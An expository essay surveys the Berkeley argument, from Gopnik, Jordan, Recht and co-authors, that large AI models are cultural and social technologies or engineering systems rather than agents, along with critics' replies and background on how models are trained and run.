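# AI as a cultural technology or an engineering discipline: the views of Alison Gopnik, Michael I. Jordan and Benjamin Recht at Berkeley

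## The people, the question and the background

A large model is a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers, trained on very large amounts of text, images or other data. Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini run on such models. Researchers disagree about what kind of thing these models are. Many people in the AI industry, and many who fear what the industry is building, treat them as early artificial minds. They see a model as an agent, a system that perceives its surroundings and acts on them to pursue goals. Others see large models as a technology that draws on the work of many people and serves many people, more like a library or a market than a person.

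Several prominent scholars who favour comparing large models to libraries and markets work at the University of California, Berkeley, among them the psychologist Alison Gopnik, the statistician Michael I. Jordan and the computer scientist Benjamin Recht. Some put the point more strongly than others. In the *Science* article *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) called talk of large models as intelligent agents "fundamentally misconceived". Jordan (2025) is milder in *A Collectivist, Economic Perspective on AI*, where he writes that likening a model to a person "seems irresistible" and that likening it to a culture is "equally valid".

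Farrell and colleagues think that classing large models with print, markets and bureaucracies should raise our estimate of what the models might do, because all three helped to remake whole societies in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. The disagreement is over which effects to prepare for, and in particular over the agentic-risk argument, which holds that capable AI systems pursuing wrong goals could resist correction and cause catastrophic harm.

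### The people

Gopnik is a professor of psychology, an affiliate professor of philosophy and a member of the Berkeley AI Research Group. She studies how children learn. She was an originator of the "theory theory", the idea that children's understanding of the world changes much as scientific theories do. She was also among the first to describe children's learning with Bayesian models, in which a learner starts with an expectation and revises it as evidence comes in. In *Alison Gopnik on Childhood Learning, AI as a Cultural Technology* (2025), an interview for the podcast Conversations with Tyler, she describes a video of her son, aged about two, with a spoon and a whole avocado. He gets very little of the avocado into his mouth, but he tries one thing after another with it and the spoon, which Gopnik regards as experimenting.

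According to the National Academy of Sciences, Gopnik works with computer scientists on AI systems that would learn by exploring, as children do. She argues that today's large models are cultural technologies, like writing, print and libraries, which give people access to what others already know. Shalizi (2025), a statistician who co-wrote the *Science* article, defines a cultural technology as one that changes how ideas and practices pass from mind to mind. He calls this position "Gopnikism".

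Jordan earned a doctorate in cognitive science, taught for ten years in MIT's department of brain and cognitive sciences, and then moved to Berkeley, where he held a chair in both computer science and statistics. He is now emeritus there and, according to the BBVA Foundation, a senior researcher at Inria, the French national institute for computer science, where he heads a chair in markets and machine learning. In 2016 an article in *Science* named him the world's most influential computer scientist, based on citation rankings. But he has never thought of himself as an AI researcher, according to Machine Learning Street Talk's *Intelligence is collective, not artificial* (2026).

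Jordan's dislike of brain metaphors predates the current models. In an interview with Gomes (2014), *Machine-Learning Maestro Michael Jordan on the Delusions of Big Data*, he called the "neuron" of a neural network a cartoon, saying that it adds up weighted inputs and applies a simple nonlinear function, as statisticians had done in logistic regression since the 1950s. He now argues that AI is a young engineering discipline, and that a large model pools the contributions of a vast number of people and should be designed as part of a market.

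Recht is a professor of electrical engineering and computer sciences. His background is in optimisation, the mathematics of finding the best choice under constraints, and he has also worked on control theory, the mathematics of systems that correct themselves by feedback, such as autopilots. In *The Irrational Decision*, Recht (2026) traces how computers came to influence human decisions. He claims that mathematical optimisation works remarkably well when the goal is clear and measurable, and that only people can settle questions of politics and value.

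Gopnik, Jordan and Recht come from different disciplines and should not be expected to share one doctrine, but their collaborations overlap. Jordan and Recht published a paper together in 2021 on how much it matters which groups of people a training set contains. The sociologist James Evans wrote the *Science* article with Gopnik, and co-wrote *How AI Fails Us* with Jordan, Siddarth, Acemoglu and others.

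Stuart Russell is the Berkeley computer scientist best known for the opposite concern. He directs the university's Center for Human-Compatible AI, according to Munk Debates' *Stuart Russell*. He co-wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a standard textbook, and then wrote *Human Compatible*, a book for general readers about the danger that machines will pursue objectives slightly different from people's. Recht's *The Rationality of the Language Machines* (2026) names Russell and the philosopher Nick Bostrom as a source of the view of intelligence that Recht rejects.

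### How developers make a large model

The work begins with pretraining. Software cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. As Lambert (2026) explains in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, the model writes by repeatedly predicting a token and adding it to the text.

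The numbers inside the network start out random, and so do its predictions. The training program takes a passage that a person wrote, looks up the probability the model assigned to the token that came next, and shifts the numbers slightly to raise it. The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of that probability, so the error is about 1.39 if the probability is 0.25, about 0.69 if it is 0.5, and zero if it is 1. Reducing the total error over trillions of tokens amounts to looking for the numbers that make the training text most probable. Statisticians call this maximum likelihood estimation and used it long before anyone applied it to text from the internet, but Recht remarks that "people don't do this."

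A model fresh from pretraining only continues text. Ask it a question and it may produce five more questions, as an exam paper would. Developers therefore train it further, usually first on examples of good answers and then on human ratings. A rater sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one. From many such choices the developers fit another network, a reward model, that gives each answer a score *r*. In the standard version, the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

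1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)),

so that equal scores mean even odds, and a lead of two points means that about 88 raters in 100 would choose A. The large model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the model's earlier behaviour. This is reinforcement learning (training by reward) from human feedback. Farrell and colleagues put the number of people who rate outputs for a living in the tens of thousands.

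Reinforcement learning can also work without the raters. Developers give the model tasks that a computer can check, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer or code that has to pass a set of tests. The model makes many attempts, the checker marks each one, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what it wrote in the attempts that passed. Nobody has to show it the intermediate steps. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted by Willison (2025), called this the "de facto new major stage" of 2025 and observed that models trained this way learn to break a problem into smaller calculations and go back and forth until they have worked it out. *LLM Training Demystified* (tw93.fun, 2026) argues that the differences between the leading models now come mostly from the work done after pretraining.

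The source of the training signal matters to the Berkeley dispute. Pretraining rewards a model for matching what people wrote, and training on ratings rewards it for answers that people like. Training on checkable tasks rewards it for correct results, whether or not anyone has ever written the solution down. People still choose the problems and build the checkers, and the model has already been trained on human text, so checkable tasks do not by themselves turn a cultural technology into something else. But "a summary of what people have written" describes pretraining much better than it describes the training that follows.

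### Running a model as an agent

On its own, a model takes in text and puts out text. To run it as an agent, developers connect it to tools, such as a web search or a command line, through a program called the harness. The harness gives the model a goal and a list of the tools it may use. When the model writes a request to use a tool, the harness carries out the request and adds the result to the text. The model then reads the longer text and writes its next request. This loop continues until the model reports that it has finished or the harness stops it. A coding agent might open a file, change a line, run the tests, read the error message and change the line again, and it can continue this way for hours.

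Developers can also train for this directly. *What RL Means for Agents* (Brown, 2025) describes how reinforcement learning ties an agent's attempts at a task to feedback that a program can verify, which makes the practice environment and the scoring rules engineering tools. Companies do not usually publish their training methods, and the speaker in a talk that AI Engineer (2025) wrote up could only suspect that Claude works well with coding tools because Anthropic had trained it on very similar interactions.

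The sceptics use these systems too. Recht finds coding agents "incredible at making code faster" and better than any automatic tuning tool he has tried. According to Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), Google claimed in May 2026 that a team of agents had built an entire operating system, reportedly from a single prompt.

The AI industry uses "agent" to mean a model in a loop with tools. Farrell and colleagues say that intelligent agents, human or animal, perceive and act on a changing external world, build new models of it, revise those models as evidence accumulates, and then design new goals. A system could meet the industry's definition but not theirs, and some of the disagreement comes from people using one word for both.

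### Earlier sceptics at Berkeley

Berkeley philosophers doubted that machines could have minds long before large models existed. Hubert Dreyfus, who joined the faculty in 1968, had already compared AI research to alchemy in a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he argued that human skill rests on bodily know-how and a feel for what matters in a situation, which nobody can write out as rules. His colleague John Searle published the Chinese room argument in 1980. It imagines a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and using a rulebook to match incoming symbols to outgoing ones. The person passes for a Chinese speaker without understanding a word, and Searle concluded that a computer that merely runs a program understands no more than that. Dreyfus's main target was hand-written rules, whereas large models learn from data. Searle's argument applies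 however well a program performs, so no test of a model's abilities could count against it. Such tests could count against Gopnik's claim, which concerns what present systems can and cannot do, and Farrell and colleagues see "no reason, in principle" why an artificial system could not one day find out truths about the world as people do. Jordan and Recht build learning algorithms, and their objections concern what such systems are good for and how people should design them, much more than whether a machine could understand. Recht's view of expertise is close to Dreyfus's. Jeremy Kun (2026), a programmer who gave Recht's *The Irrational Decision* a mixed review, singles out its suggestion that science cannot capture how an expert decides under pressure. Henry Farrell recalls in *AI has limits, even if many AI people can't see them* that Recht has also revived the word "alchemy" to describe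 a field whose practitioners often cannot say why one method works and another fails.

### The main texts

- April 2018: Jordan, *Artificial Intelligence: The Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet*
- December 2021: Siddarth and colleagues, *How AI Fails Us*
- October 2023: Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and Gopnik, *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*
- February 2025: Gopnik, *Stone Soup AI*, which Willison (2025) excerpted that month
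- March 2025: Farrell and colleagues, *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*
- July 2025, revised in November: Jordan, *A Collectivist, Economic Perspective on AI*
- August 2025: Recht, *The Banal Evil of AI Safety*
- March 2026: Recht, *The Irrational Decision*
- May 2026: Recht, *The Rationality of the Language Machines*
- May 2026: Farrell and Shalizi, *AI as Social Technology*

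## The argument that large models are cultural technologies

The *Science* article of March 2025 is the best-known statement of Gopnik's view, and it is only four pages long. Farrell, Gopnik, Shalizi and Evans do not set out their reasoning as a list of steps, but it runs roughly like this:

1. A cultural technology changes how people get information from one another. A social technology, such as a market or an election, coordinates many people by summarising what they know or want.
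2. Large models estimate the statistical patterns in an enormous body of text and images that people made, and people use the models to find and rework that material.
3. Large models therefore do the work of cultural and social technologies.
4. An intelligent agent learns about a changing world by acting on it, and sets itself new goals.
5. Large models do not do this. They generate likely text and images, with no conception of truth or falsity.
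6. More data and computing power will not turn them into agents.
7. So people should think of large models primarily as a new cultural and social technology, and should look to the history of print, markets and bureaucracies to judge what they will do.

Steps 1 to 3 could all be true of an agent. Schoolteachers and translators, for example, are agents who pass on what other people found out. The claim that large models are not agents therefore depends on steps 4 to 6.

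### What makes a technology cultural

Every technology is cultural in the weak sense that people learn it from other people. In *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2025), Shalizi uses a stricter definition, under which a cultural technology changes how ideas pass from one mind to another. Ideas always pass through something outside both minds, such as speech, a diagram or a demonstration. Writing and sound recording changed this process, while the steam engine changed people's lives without changing how they share ideas. Farrell and colleagues also separate the kind of technology from the size of its effects, and suggest that Wikipedia may be a cultural technology with rather limited effects.

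Shalizi explains a model's part in the passage in terms of probability. The model contains an estimate of how probable any sequence of text is. A prompt *c* narrows the estimate, and the model draws its output *x* from

P(x | c),

the estimated distribution of texts that come after *c*. Hardly any prompt appears word for word in the training text, so a simple tally of what followed it would usually come back empty. The model gets round this by smoothing, which means treating contexts that look different as similar and borrowing from one to respond to another. Smoothing lets it give a sensible answer to a question nobody has asked before. It also makes the model ignore some distinctions.

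Shalizi concludes that large models are "not so much minds as a new form of information retrieval". This stretches the word "retrieval", since the models often produce text that did not exist until someone asked for it. Libraries alone are therefore a poor comparison, and the *Science* article adds markets, bureaucracies and elections.

### Summaries that lose information

Unlike a library catalogue, which points to documents without changing them, markets and governments produce something new. Farrell and colleagues call it a lossy representation because it is incomplete and selective, and the original can't be recovered from it. Their first example is the economist Friedrich Hayek's account of prices. If the price of copper doubles, a manufacturer knows to use less copper, but can't tell from the price whether a mine flooded or a new factory opened. An election result similarly compresses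 millions of opinions, and gross domestic product compresses a year of economic activity. In Inner Cosmos' *What if AI is not actually intelligent?* (2025), a podcast interview with the neuroscientist David Eagleman, Gopnik imagines someone who wants to exchange two turnips for some beads and has to bargain separately with each possible partner. With a market, billions of people can trade by looking at a price.

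Summaries can do damage by leaving things out. Farrell and colleagues blame the 2008 financial crisis partly on central banks, which watched a few key variables while instability built up in the housing market. *AI as Social Technology* takes an older case from the historian William Cronon. Grain traders in nineteenth-century Chicago sorted the crop into a few grades so that buyers did not have to inspect every load. The owners of the grain elevators bought from farmers and then mixed good grain with poor until the blend only just qualified for the better grade. The farmers felt they were being robbed but struggled to explain how, because the rules looked technical.

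Farrell and colleagues borrow the writer Ted Chiang's comparison of a model to a JPEG, an image file that saves space by throwing away detail. A model loses detail unevenly because training reduces its average error. It does best in situations that were common in its training data and worst in those that were rare or absent.

The analogy with prices is looser than the one with image files. On an exchange, a price moves within seconds of people acting on it, while developers retrain the largest models only at long intervals, as *AI as Social Technology* acknowledges. People can also ask a model to explain its answer in terms a ten-year-old would understand, which they can't do with a price. Farrell and colleagues allow for this difference when they say that large models let people carry out operations on a whole body of culture, such as turning ornate prose into plain language. But the range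 of those operations is the surprising thing about large models, and calling the models summaries does little to explain it.

### Truth, and the appearance of a mind

Models sometimes state falsehoods fluently, which the field calls hallucination. Farrell and colleagues attribute this to the models having "no conception of truth and falsity", though they add that developers can take practical steps to reduce it. On Conversations with Tyler, Gopnik explains it by the goal of training. She says that even a baby's learning is aimed at getting the world right, whereas developers train a model to produce the sort of thing a person will like.

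That is good evidence about what training rewards, but weaker evidence about what a trained model contains. People write far more true sentences than false ones about capital cities and boiling points, so a model that predicts their sentences well must have learned a lot about both subjects. The argument is stronger where a popular belief is false, because pretraining then favours the belief over the truth.

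Farrell and colleagues argue that people mistake large models for agents because large impersonal systems are hard to think about, so people turn them into characters. People talk about what the market wants, for example, and the law treats companies as persons. Storytellers have always passed on information through invented agents, and Farrell and colleagues call chatbots "the successor to Hercules, Anansi, and Peter Rabbit". Farrell (2025), in *Large language models are cultural technologies. What might that mean?*, adds an explanation from the anthropologist Scott Atran, who argues that evolution made people so quick to detect predators, prey and protectors that they also see faces in clouds and hear voices in the wind. Also, until recently, almost every sentence that anyone heard or read came from a person. Gopnik points out that Socrates similarly worried that readers would treat a book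 as if it were someone they could talk to.

This weakens one common reason for believing that machines have minds, which is that talking to a chatbot feels like talking to somebody. But it does not show that chatbots lack minds, because the mechanism Atran describes evolved to detect real predators and also responds when a real agent is present.

### Imitation, innovation and stone soup

In their 2023 paper *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and Gopnik had already drawn the contrast behind step 5. Culture needs both people who discover things and people who pass them on. Discovery means solving what they call an inverse problem, working back from sensory data to the structure of the world that produced them. Children and scientists do this by acting on the world and watching what happens, while a model works from the text that people wrote afterwards.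 The three psychologists therefore see models as a means of transmission, able to organise and spread what people know but poorly placed to add to it.

On Inner Cosmos, Gopnik illustrates the contrast with grandmothers. Women live long past the age of childbearing, and grandmothers spend much of that time telling younger people what they have learned. Their grandchildren start from that knowledge and discover new things, which they will tell their own grandchildren. If everyone only listened to their grandmothers, knowledge would not advance.

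Gopnik thinks a model can do more than repeat itself. Developers can raise a setting called the temperature, which makes the model choose unlikely words more often. But she objects that this variety is random, and that the model does not sort the plausible suggestions from the irrelevant ones. She contrasts this with a four-year-old who saw the clock high up on Berkeley's bell tower and wondered why anyone had put it there. He decided it must be so that the students and the children couldn't break it. An adult would not have thought of that, but it makes sense. One remark cannot show what a model is unable to do, and Gopnik's experiments with children are a better test.

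Eagleman complicated this argument by pointing to gaps between the things people know, some of which a model can fill by combining ideas that nobody had put together. The *Science* article goes further, suggesting that large models could find patterns "invisible to any particular human". Even on its account, then, a technology of transmission could turn up things that no person knew. The remaining contrast is about checking ideas against the world. Gopnik notes that Einstein's idea was not enough by itself, and that other people had to measure eclipses.

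Gopnik also makes the case with two stories, which she compared in *The Golem vs. Stone Soup*, an invited talk at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS (Gopnik, 2024), and also tells on Inner Cosmos. In the first, a rabbi in Prague brings a clay figure, the golem, to life to defend his community, and it then runs amok. Gopnik thinks most people, including many in the AI industry, have this plot in mind when they think about AI. She prefers the second story, in which visitors come to a village, are refused food, and announce that they will make soup from stones. They say it would be even better with an onion and a carrot, and a villager fetches some. Others bring barley, buttermilk and a chicken. In the end, the villagers marvel at the wonderful soup that came from stones.

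In Gopnik's modern version of the story, some technology executives promise to make artificial general intelligence, a machine as capable as a person in every area, from a few algorithms. They say more data would improve it, so computer users hand over their writing and pictures. The machine still says stupid things, so other people rate its answers, including villagers in Kenya who are paid very little. The users then learn to word their requests carefully. In the end, everyone is amazed at what the executives have made from a few algorithms.

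Gopnik means the stone soup comparison to be cheerful as well as debunking, because a soup that everyone has contributed to is better than anything one cook could make. The comparison rightly credits the contributors, but it goes too far in implying that the algorithms add nothing, as the stones add nothing to the soup. Much of the text was on the internet for years before anyone had a useful chatbot, so the algorithms must contribute something. To find out how much, Shalizi suggests taking a quite different method of learning sequences, such as one descended from the Lempel-Ziv algorithms used to compress files, and giving it the same resources as a modern model. He accepts that it might do worse, but thinks the way it failed would be instructive.

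### Asking a chatbot for a cover letter

The main example in the *Science* article is a person who asks a chatbot to help write a job application. Farrell and colleagues say that this person is "really engaging in a technically mediated relationship" with thousands of earlier applicants, millions of other letter writers, and the workers who rated the model's answers. The usual view is that the person is dealing with an assistant that reads the job advertisement and thinks about what to say.

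Her request supplies the condition *c*, and the model generates the sort of text that tends to follow such a request. That text reflects how earlier applicants opened, what order they put their experience in, and how much they boasted. The raters' preferences have since influenced its tone. Shalizi says it also draws on people who wrote job-hunting handbooks. If she had asked for code, he says, the model would have connected her with the people who used to answer questions on the programming site Stack Overflow.

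Researchers with access to a model and its training text can partly trace these connections. They use influence functions, which estimate how an output would change if a particular document had counted for more or less in training.

A cover letter is a good example for the theory because it is mostly formula. Shalizi borrows a distinction from the historian Jacques Barzun, who held that intelligence belongs to an individual and dies with them, while intellect is intelligence that a community has stored. Barzun's example is the alphabet, which millions of people learn though they could never have invented it. Shalizi thinks that large models have learned nearly all existing formulas and templates, and that they offer intellect. He does not mean this as a put-down, because formulas are useful. Readers of a scientific paper, for example, can find the reagents quickly because every paper in the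 field has the same layout.

Describing the letter this way raises questions that calling the model an "assistant" obscures, such as what the earlier writers are owed. But no earlier applicant had this woman's career and wanted this job, so something other than those writers had to fit the formula to her facts. Proponents of this view can answer that smoothing does this, which is true in a sense, but smoothing then includes a task that most people would call judgement if a human assistant did it.

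### How far the claim reaches

The view allows that large models may matter a great deal, though it is easy to mistake for a dismissal. Underwood calls it a somewhat more positive response than that of researchers who wrote the models off as "parrots". Gopnik likes to compare large models with a kitten. A kitten is a genuinely intelligent agent, but bringing one home will probably not change the world much, whereas print did. Earlier societies managed such technologies by building further institutions around them. Farrell and colleagues list editors, peer review and libel law for print, and deposit insurance and securities regulation for markets, and they stress that people had to work hard to get them.

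The authors accept that artificial agents are possible in principle and mention robotics work that attempts something similar, although all such systems were "far from these human capacities" when they wrote. Gopnik's group has asked what would happen if a reinforcement-learning system tried to gain information, or to work out causes and effects, instead of aiming for a high score.

Their claim about scaling is narrower than it sounds, because they define scaling as adding data and computing power to current designs. It is quite plausible that this alone yields only a better estimate of the same patterns. But the claim does not cover new kinds of training, or connecting a model to tools and leaving it to work. The article's only comment on models that write out their reasoning before they answer is that even these "regularly begin from dialogue with their human users", which is also true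 of most employees' tasks, since they begin with a request. Reinforcement learning on checkable problems is a more serious challenge to step 5 than more of the same pretraining would be.

The claim also varies in strength. The *Science* article says that large models should not be viewed "primarily" as agents, and elsewhere that they are "fundamentally different" from agents. On Inner Cosmos, Gopnik calls the agent view a category mistake, which in philosophy means an error like asking how much the number seven weighs. If that were right, no improvement in the models could make them agents. But she also says that AI might one day produce real agents and that this is "a much much harder lift", which treats agency as something AI has not yet reached. This second view is easier to defend, and experiments can provide evidence for or against it.

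### The 2026 restatement

Farrell and Shalizi returned to the argument in *AI as Social Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in May 2026. They say less about culture than before and more about power. Their central term is "coarse-graining", a simplified representation of something complicated, meant to keep the parts that matter. Macaques, for example, exchange signals of submission, which give the troop a rough shared record of who would beat whom, so no monkey has to remember every fight. People need such records for millions of strangers. Farrell and Shalizi follow Herbert Simon, a political scientist, economist and AI pioneer, in thinking that people build markets and bureaucracies because individuals can process so little information by themselves. They propose comparing AI with these older institutions by asking what information each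 one discards and who benefits from its being discarded.

They use government as their example. Some enthusiasts expect AI to replace officials and carry out a leader's orders without distortion. Shortly after the 2024 American election, a co-author asked a person close to DOGE, Elon Musk's project to cut the federal government, whether firing large numbers of expert staff would be a problem. The person said no, because artificial general intelligence would arrive in 2026.

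Farrell and Shalizi think this misunderstands what officials do. Officials spend much of their time choosing between goals that have no common measure. The Work Projects Administration, an American public-works agency of the Depression, had to balance stimulating the economy against helping the unemployed immediately. The essay quotes Recht's remark that "you can't optimize a trade-off." A model would not necessarily make leaders better informed, either. Chinese provincial officials already massage the growth figures their superiors judge them by, and officials could learn to doctor the documents that a model reads. A model that sorts public comments on an agency's plans will probably be good at finding the common themes but bad at noticing the one letter containing something the agency did not know.

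They also expect benefits. Models are very good at translating between the jargons of different armed services, and could piece together information scattered across a government's offices. They bet that a bureaucracy full of AI will be harder to control than its critics or promoters think.

The restatement is more robust than the *Science* article in one way. Farrell and Shalizi say that a system approximating general intelligence would still be lossy, so their account of institutions would survive the arrival of artificial agents. The account therefore gives no reason to think that agents will not arrive. Lossiness does not distinguish models from minds, since every animal that learns has to simplify, as the macaques do. Farrell and Shalizi do not really argue the matter, but they grant that all these questions may become irrelevant "when the bots come marching in", which they call a hope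 and not a forecast.

Farrell's *Understanding AI as a social technology*, based on a lecture in Naples, describes the continuity with older institutions more vividly. AI engineers began comparing language models to shoggoths, the shapeless servants in an H. P. Lovecraft story that rebel against their masters. Farrell and Shalizi reply that people have lived among shoggoths for centuries, in the form of markets and bureaucracies. These have a drive to expand but no purpose, and they can crush a person without malice. A system can therefore be dangerous without having a mind, which matters for the agentic-risk argument.

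### Farrell's four versions

People who agree that large models are cultural technologies can mean quite different things by it. In a 2025 essay, Farrell describes four positions and deliberately does not ask which is right.

Gopnikism treats culture as a store of useful information that people have gathered about the world by experiment. Interactionism, which Farrell associates with the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber, is about the people who receive information. People are fairly good at noticing when someone is trying to fool them, but they may miss a model's mistakes, because the model is not trying to fool anyone and a wrong guess can sound more likely than the truth. Two scholars whom Farrell quotes fear that what seems true will slowly diverge from what is true.

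In *Language Machines*, Leif Weatherby describes structuralism as the view that language is a system whose main properties do not depend on anyone's intentions or on the world it describes. A structuralist therefore does not see a model's lack of contact with the world as a defect. On this view, models produce culture, and so do people, who are partly products of impersonal systems.

The fourth position comes from an article in *Nature* by Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds, who describe what a chatbot does as role play. They compare it to a game of twenty questions in which the player answering has not chosen an object in advance, as a human would. The model's answers leave many objects possible, and it produces one that fits when the game ends. In the same way, a conversation leaves many characters possible. Someone who steers it towards the science-fiction cliché of the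 rogue AI may get a rogue AI, but on this account that does not reveal a hidden self, because there was none. Shanahan expects the line between playing a character and really having one to blur, however, as such systems do more in the world.

Only Gopnikism depends on a sharp distinction between passing on knowledge and discovering it. Structuralists do not draw one, and Shanahan would like a less rigid division between agents and everything else. So someone can accept that large models are cultural technologies and still think they are, or are becoming, agents.

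### Does being made of culture rule out being an agent?

The obvious objection is that people are shaped by culture too. A woman learns her language, her arithmetic and nearly everything she knows about history from others, and she is still an agent. So the human origin of a model's knowledge cannot rule it out as an agent.

The best answer in the *Science* article is the account of agents behind step 4. People absorb culture, but they also perceive the world and act on it, revise what they were taught when the evidence goes against it, and come up with goals of their own. Without creatures who do this, culture would have nothing to transmit. The answer works, but it makes the argument depend much less on what a model is made of than on what it can do, which is a question for experiment.

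Shalizi writes that large models have no beliefs, desires or intentions, and not even goals in the sense in which a thermostat has one. In his view, telling a model to be an agent just makes it produce the kind of text that would follow a description of an agent. This is persuasive for a model that answers once and stops, but less so for a coding agent that keeps changing a program until the tests pass. A thermostat compares the temperature with a target and acts on the difference, and the coding agent does at least the equivalent with its test results.

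Lederman and Mahowald (2024) had published a philosophical reply to Gopnik, *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, before the *Science* article appeared. They named her position "bibliotechnism" and began by defending it against the objection that models must do more than transmit text, because they write meaningful sentences found in no book. Their example is a toy model that picks each word according to how often it followed the previous few words in a collection of text. This model can produce a sentence that nobody wrote, but the sentence gets its meaning from the people who wrote the original text. Lederman and Mahowald argue that the same can be true of modern systems.

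They then raise a harder case, in which a model makes up a new name and uses it to refer to something new. No earlier writer used that name for that thing, so it is hard to see whom the model borrowed the reference from. Bibliotechnism can explain such cases, they say, but only by becoming so complicated that there is little reason left to hold it. It is simpler to suppose that the model has beliefs, desires and intentions. According to interpretationism, to have such states is to behave in ways that they explain well, so the new names would be evidence that the model has them.

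The argument depends on interpretationism, which is a large assumption, and it won't persuade anyone who agrees with Searle that behaviour can never settle whether a system has beliefs and desires. For those who give interpretationism some credence, the argument counts directly against Shalizi's flat denial. It is weaker against step 4, which requires more than beliefs and desires.

Tyler Cowen, the economist who hosts Conversations with Tyler, told Gopnik in late 2025 that the *Science* article leaves out reasoning models, which he said now prove theorems and make small discoveries that were not on the internet. Gopnik replied that reasoning leaves patterns in text like anything else. People have written out how they solved mathematical problems, step by step, and a model can find the general pattern in those steps and reproduce it somewhere new. She said she would be impressed if models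 designed experiments that revealed something nobody around them knew. Cowen said that they already did so in biology, and she did not address the example.

Mathematics is a difficult case for Gopnik's argument because her contrast between transmission and truth depends on contact with an external world, and mathematicians prove theorems without running experiments. A previously unknown proof is new knowledge, and checking it takes only logic.

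Cowen then argued that the best models made up fewer and fewer things and could beat a very good lawyer on a typical question. Gopnik asked him whether he or the Berkeley library knows more. Similarly, the legal code contains more law than any lawyer knows, but nobody considers it a lawyer. A lawyer's job is to read a client's letter and work out which clauses apply. A legal code can't do that, but Cowen said the model did it well.

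She gave a better reply when he said that the model had solved a new economics problem he had written out, and that most economists had not. She asked whether the model had produced a new insight about economics or had used the apparatus that economists already had. The distinction is reasonable, but most economists also spend most of their time applying existing apparatus to new problems. She did not claim to know how far the models would get, saying, "We'll see what the outcomes are going to be."

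## The argument that AI is an engineering discipline

While Gopnik's argument concerns what large models are, Jordan is more interested in what people should be building. He set out his view well before ChatGPT, in *Artificial Intelligence: The Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet*, an essay he posted online in April 2018. The *Harvard Data Science Review* published it in its first issue in 2019, with eleven comments from other researchers and his reply.

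### The ultrasound scan

Conversable Economist's *Is AI Just Recycled Intelligence, Which Needs Economics to Help It Along?* (2019) reprints Jordan's main example, which is about a scan his wife had during a pregnancy some fourteen years earlier. A geneticist pointed out white spots around the heart of the fetus, called them markers for Down syndrome, and said the risk had gone up to 1 in 20. The couple could find out for certain through amniocentesis, in which a doctor draws fluid from the womb with a needle, but the test had roughly a 1 in 300 chance of killing the fetus.

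Jordan looked up where the numbers came from. British researchers had linked the spots to Down syndrome a decade earlier, using a machine with a few hundred fewer pixels per square inch. He suspected that the newer machine was picking up noise that looked like the spots in the British study. When he told the geneticist, she said this explained why diagnoses had risen when the new machine arrived a few years earlier. The couple declined the test, and Jordan's wife gave birth to a healthy girl.

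Bayes' rule shows how a better machine can produce a worse diagnosis:

odds after the scan = odds before the scan × (share of affected fetuses with spots ÷ share of unaffected fetuses with spots)

Suppose the odds that a fetus is affected are 1 to 380 before the scan, and spots are 20 times as common in affected fetuses. Seeing spots then raises the odds to 1 to 19, a risk of 1 in 20. If a sharper machine shows spots in ten times as many unaffected fetuses but no more of the affected ones, spots are only twice as common in affected fetuses. The true risk is then about 1 in 190, but the clinic still quotes 1 in 20. Three hundred tests would find about 15 affected fetuses at a risk of 1 in 20 but only one or two at 1 in 190, and would kill one fetus in either case.

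The arithmetic in the story was right, but the system carried a statistic from one machine to another without a record of where it came from, which database researchers call provenance. Jordan estimated that many thousands of people around the world had heard the same diagnosis that day, and that some babies had died needlessly. This was a back-of-the-envelope calculation, though the geneticist's remark is consistent with it. Jordan, a statistician and the patient's husband, caught the error, and a machine that questioned the statistic as he did might have caught it too, but hospitals can't rely on patients' families to find such errors.

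### Three things that people call AI

In his essay, Jordan distinguishes three projects called AI. Human-imitative AI, the original aim of the 1950s, seeks to build a machine with human intelligence. Intelligence augmentation uses computers and data to extend what people can do. For example, a search engine extends memory. Intelligent infrastructure is a web of computers, data and physical things that supports a whole area of life, such as transport or medicine. The ultrasound clinic was part of such a web, although nobody had designed it as one.

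Jordan has no objection to human-imitative AI as a science, but he objects to people treating it as the way to achieve intelligence augmentation and intelligent infrastructure. He wrote that civil engineers did not begin by trying to make an artificial bricklayer, and that people who wanted chemical factories should not have first built an artificial chemist to design them. Similarly, he argued that a city full of self-driving cars needs something closer to an elaborate air traffic control system than to thousands of separate artificial drivers.

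The chemist comparison is persuasive as long as an artificial chemist is harder to build than a factory. That assumption was safe in 2018 but is less safe now that developers train one general model and apply it to programming, law or biology. Recht himself uses such a model to speed up his code.

Jordan repeated the argument in AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021), a debate with Stephen José Hanson, a psychologist who directs the brain-imaging centre at Rutgers University. Hanson had rebutted the essay in *AI: Nope, the revolution is here and this time it is the real thing*. He was more bothered than Jordan that nobody understood how neural networks worked, but he would not dismiss what they could do. At a conference in about 2017, he had asked some Google researchers how their translation system dealt with syntax. They told him that they didn't know much about syntax and were not really working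 with a linguist, but their translations were phenomenal. Jordan said he didn't think this way of working would be very successful in the real world, and Hanson answered that it already was. Hanson was right, and today's large models are built the same way, by learning from enormous amounts of text with little linguistic theory.

They also disagreed about what to credit. Jordan called the game-playing systems of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, "a parlour trick" with beautiful mathematics underneath. He admired its work on how proteins fold but would not call it AI, describing it as "optimization and biological knowledge brought together in a good engineering way." That may well be accurate, but if every success counts as optimisation, none can count in favour of AI, and the dispute becomes one about labels. Jordan also pointed out that backpropagation, the method for working out how to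 adjust each number in a network, repeats mathematics that control engineers already had in the 1960s. Hanson replied that David Rumelhart, the psychologist who developed it for neural networks, had come from a completely different direction. Comparing networks to the brain can lead someone to a useful method even if the comparison is wrong.

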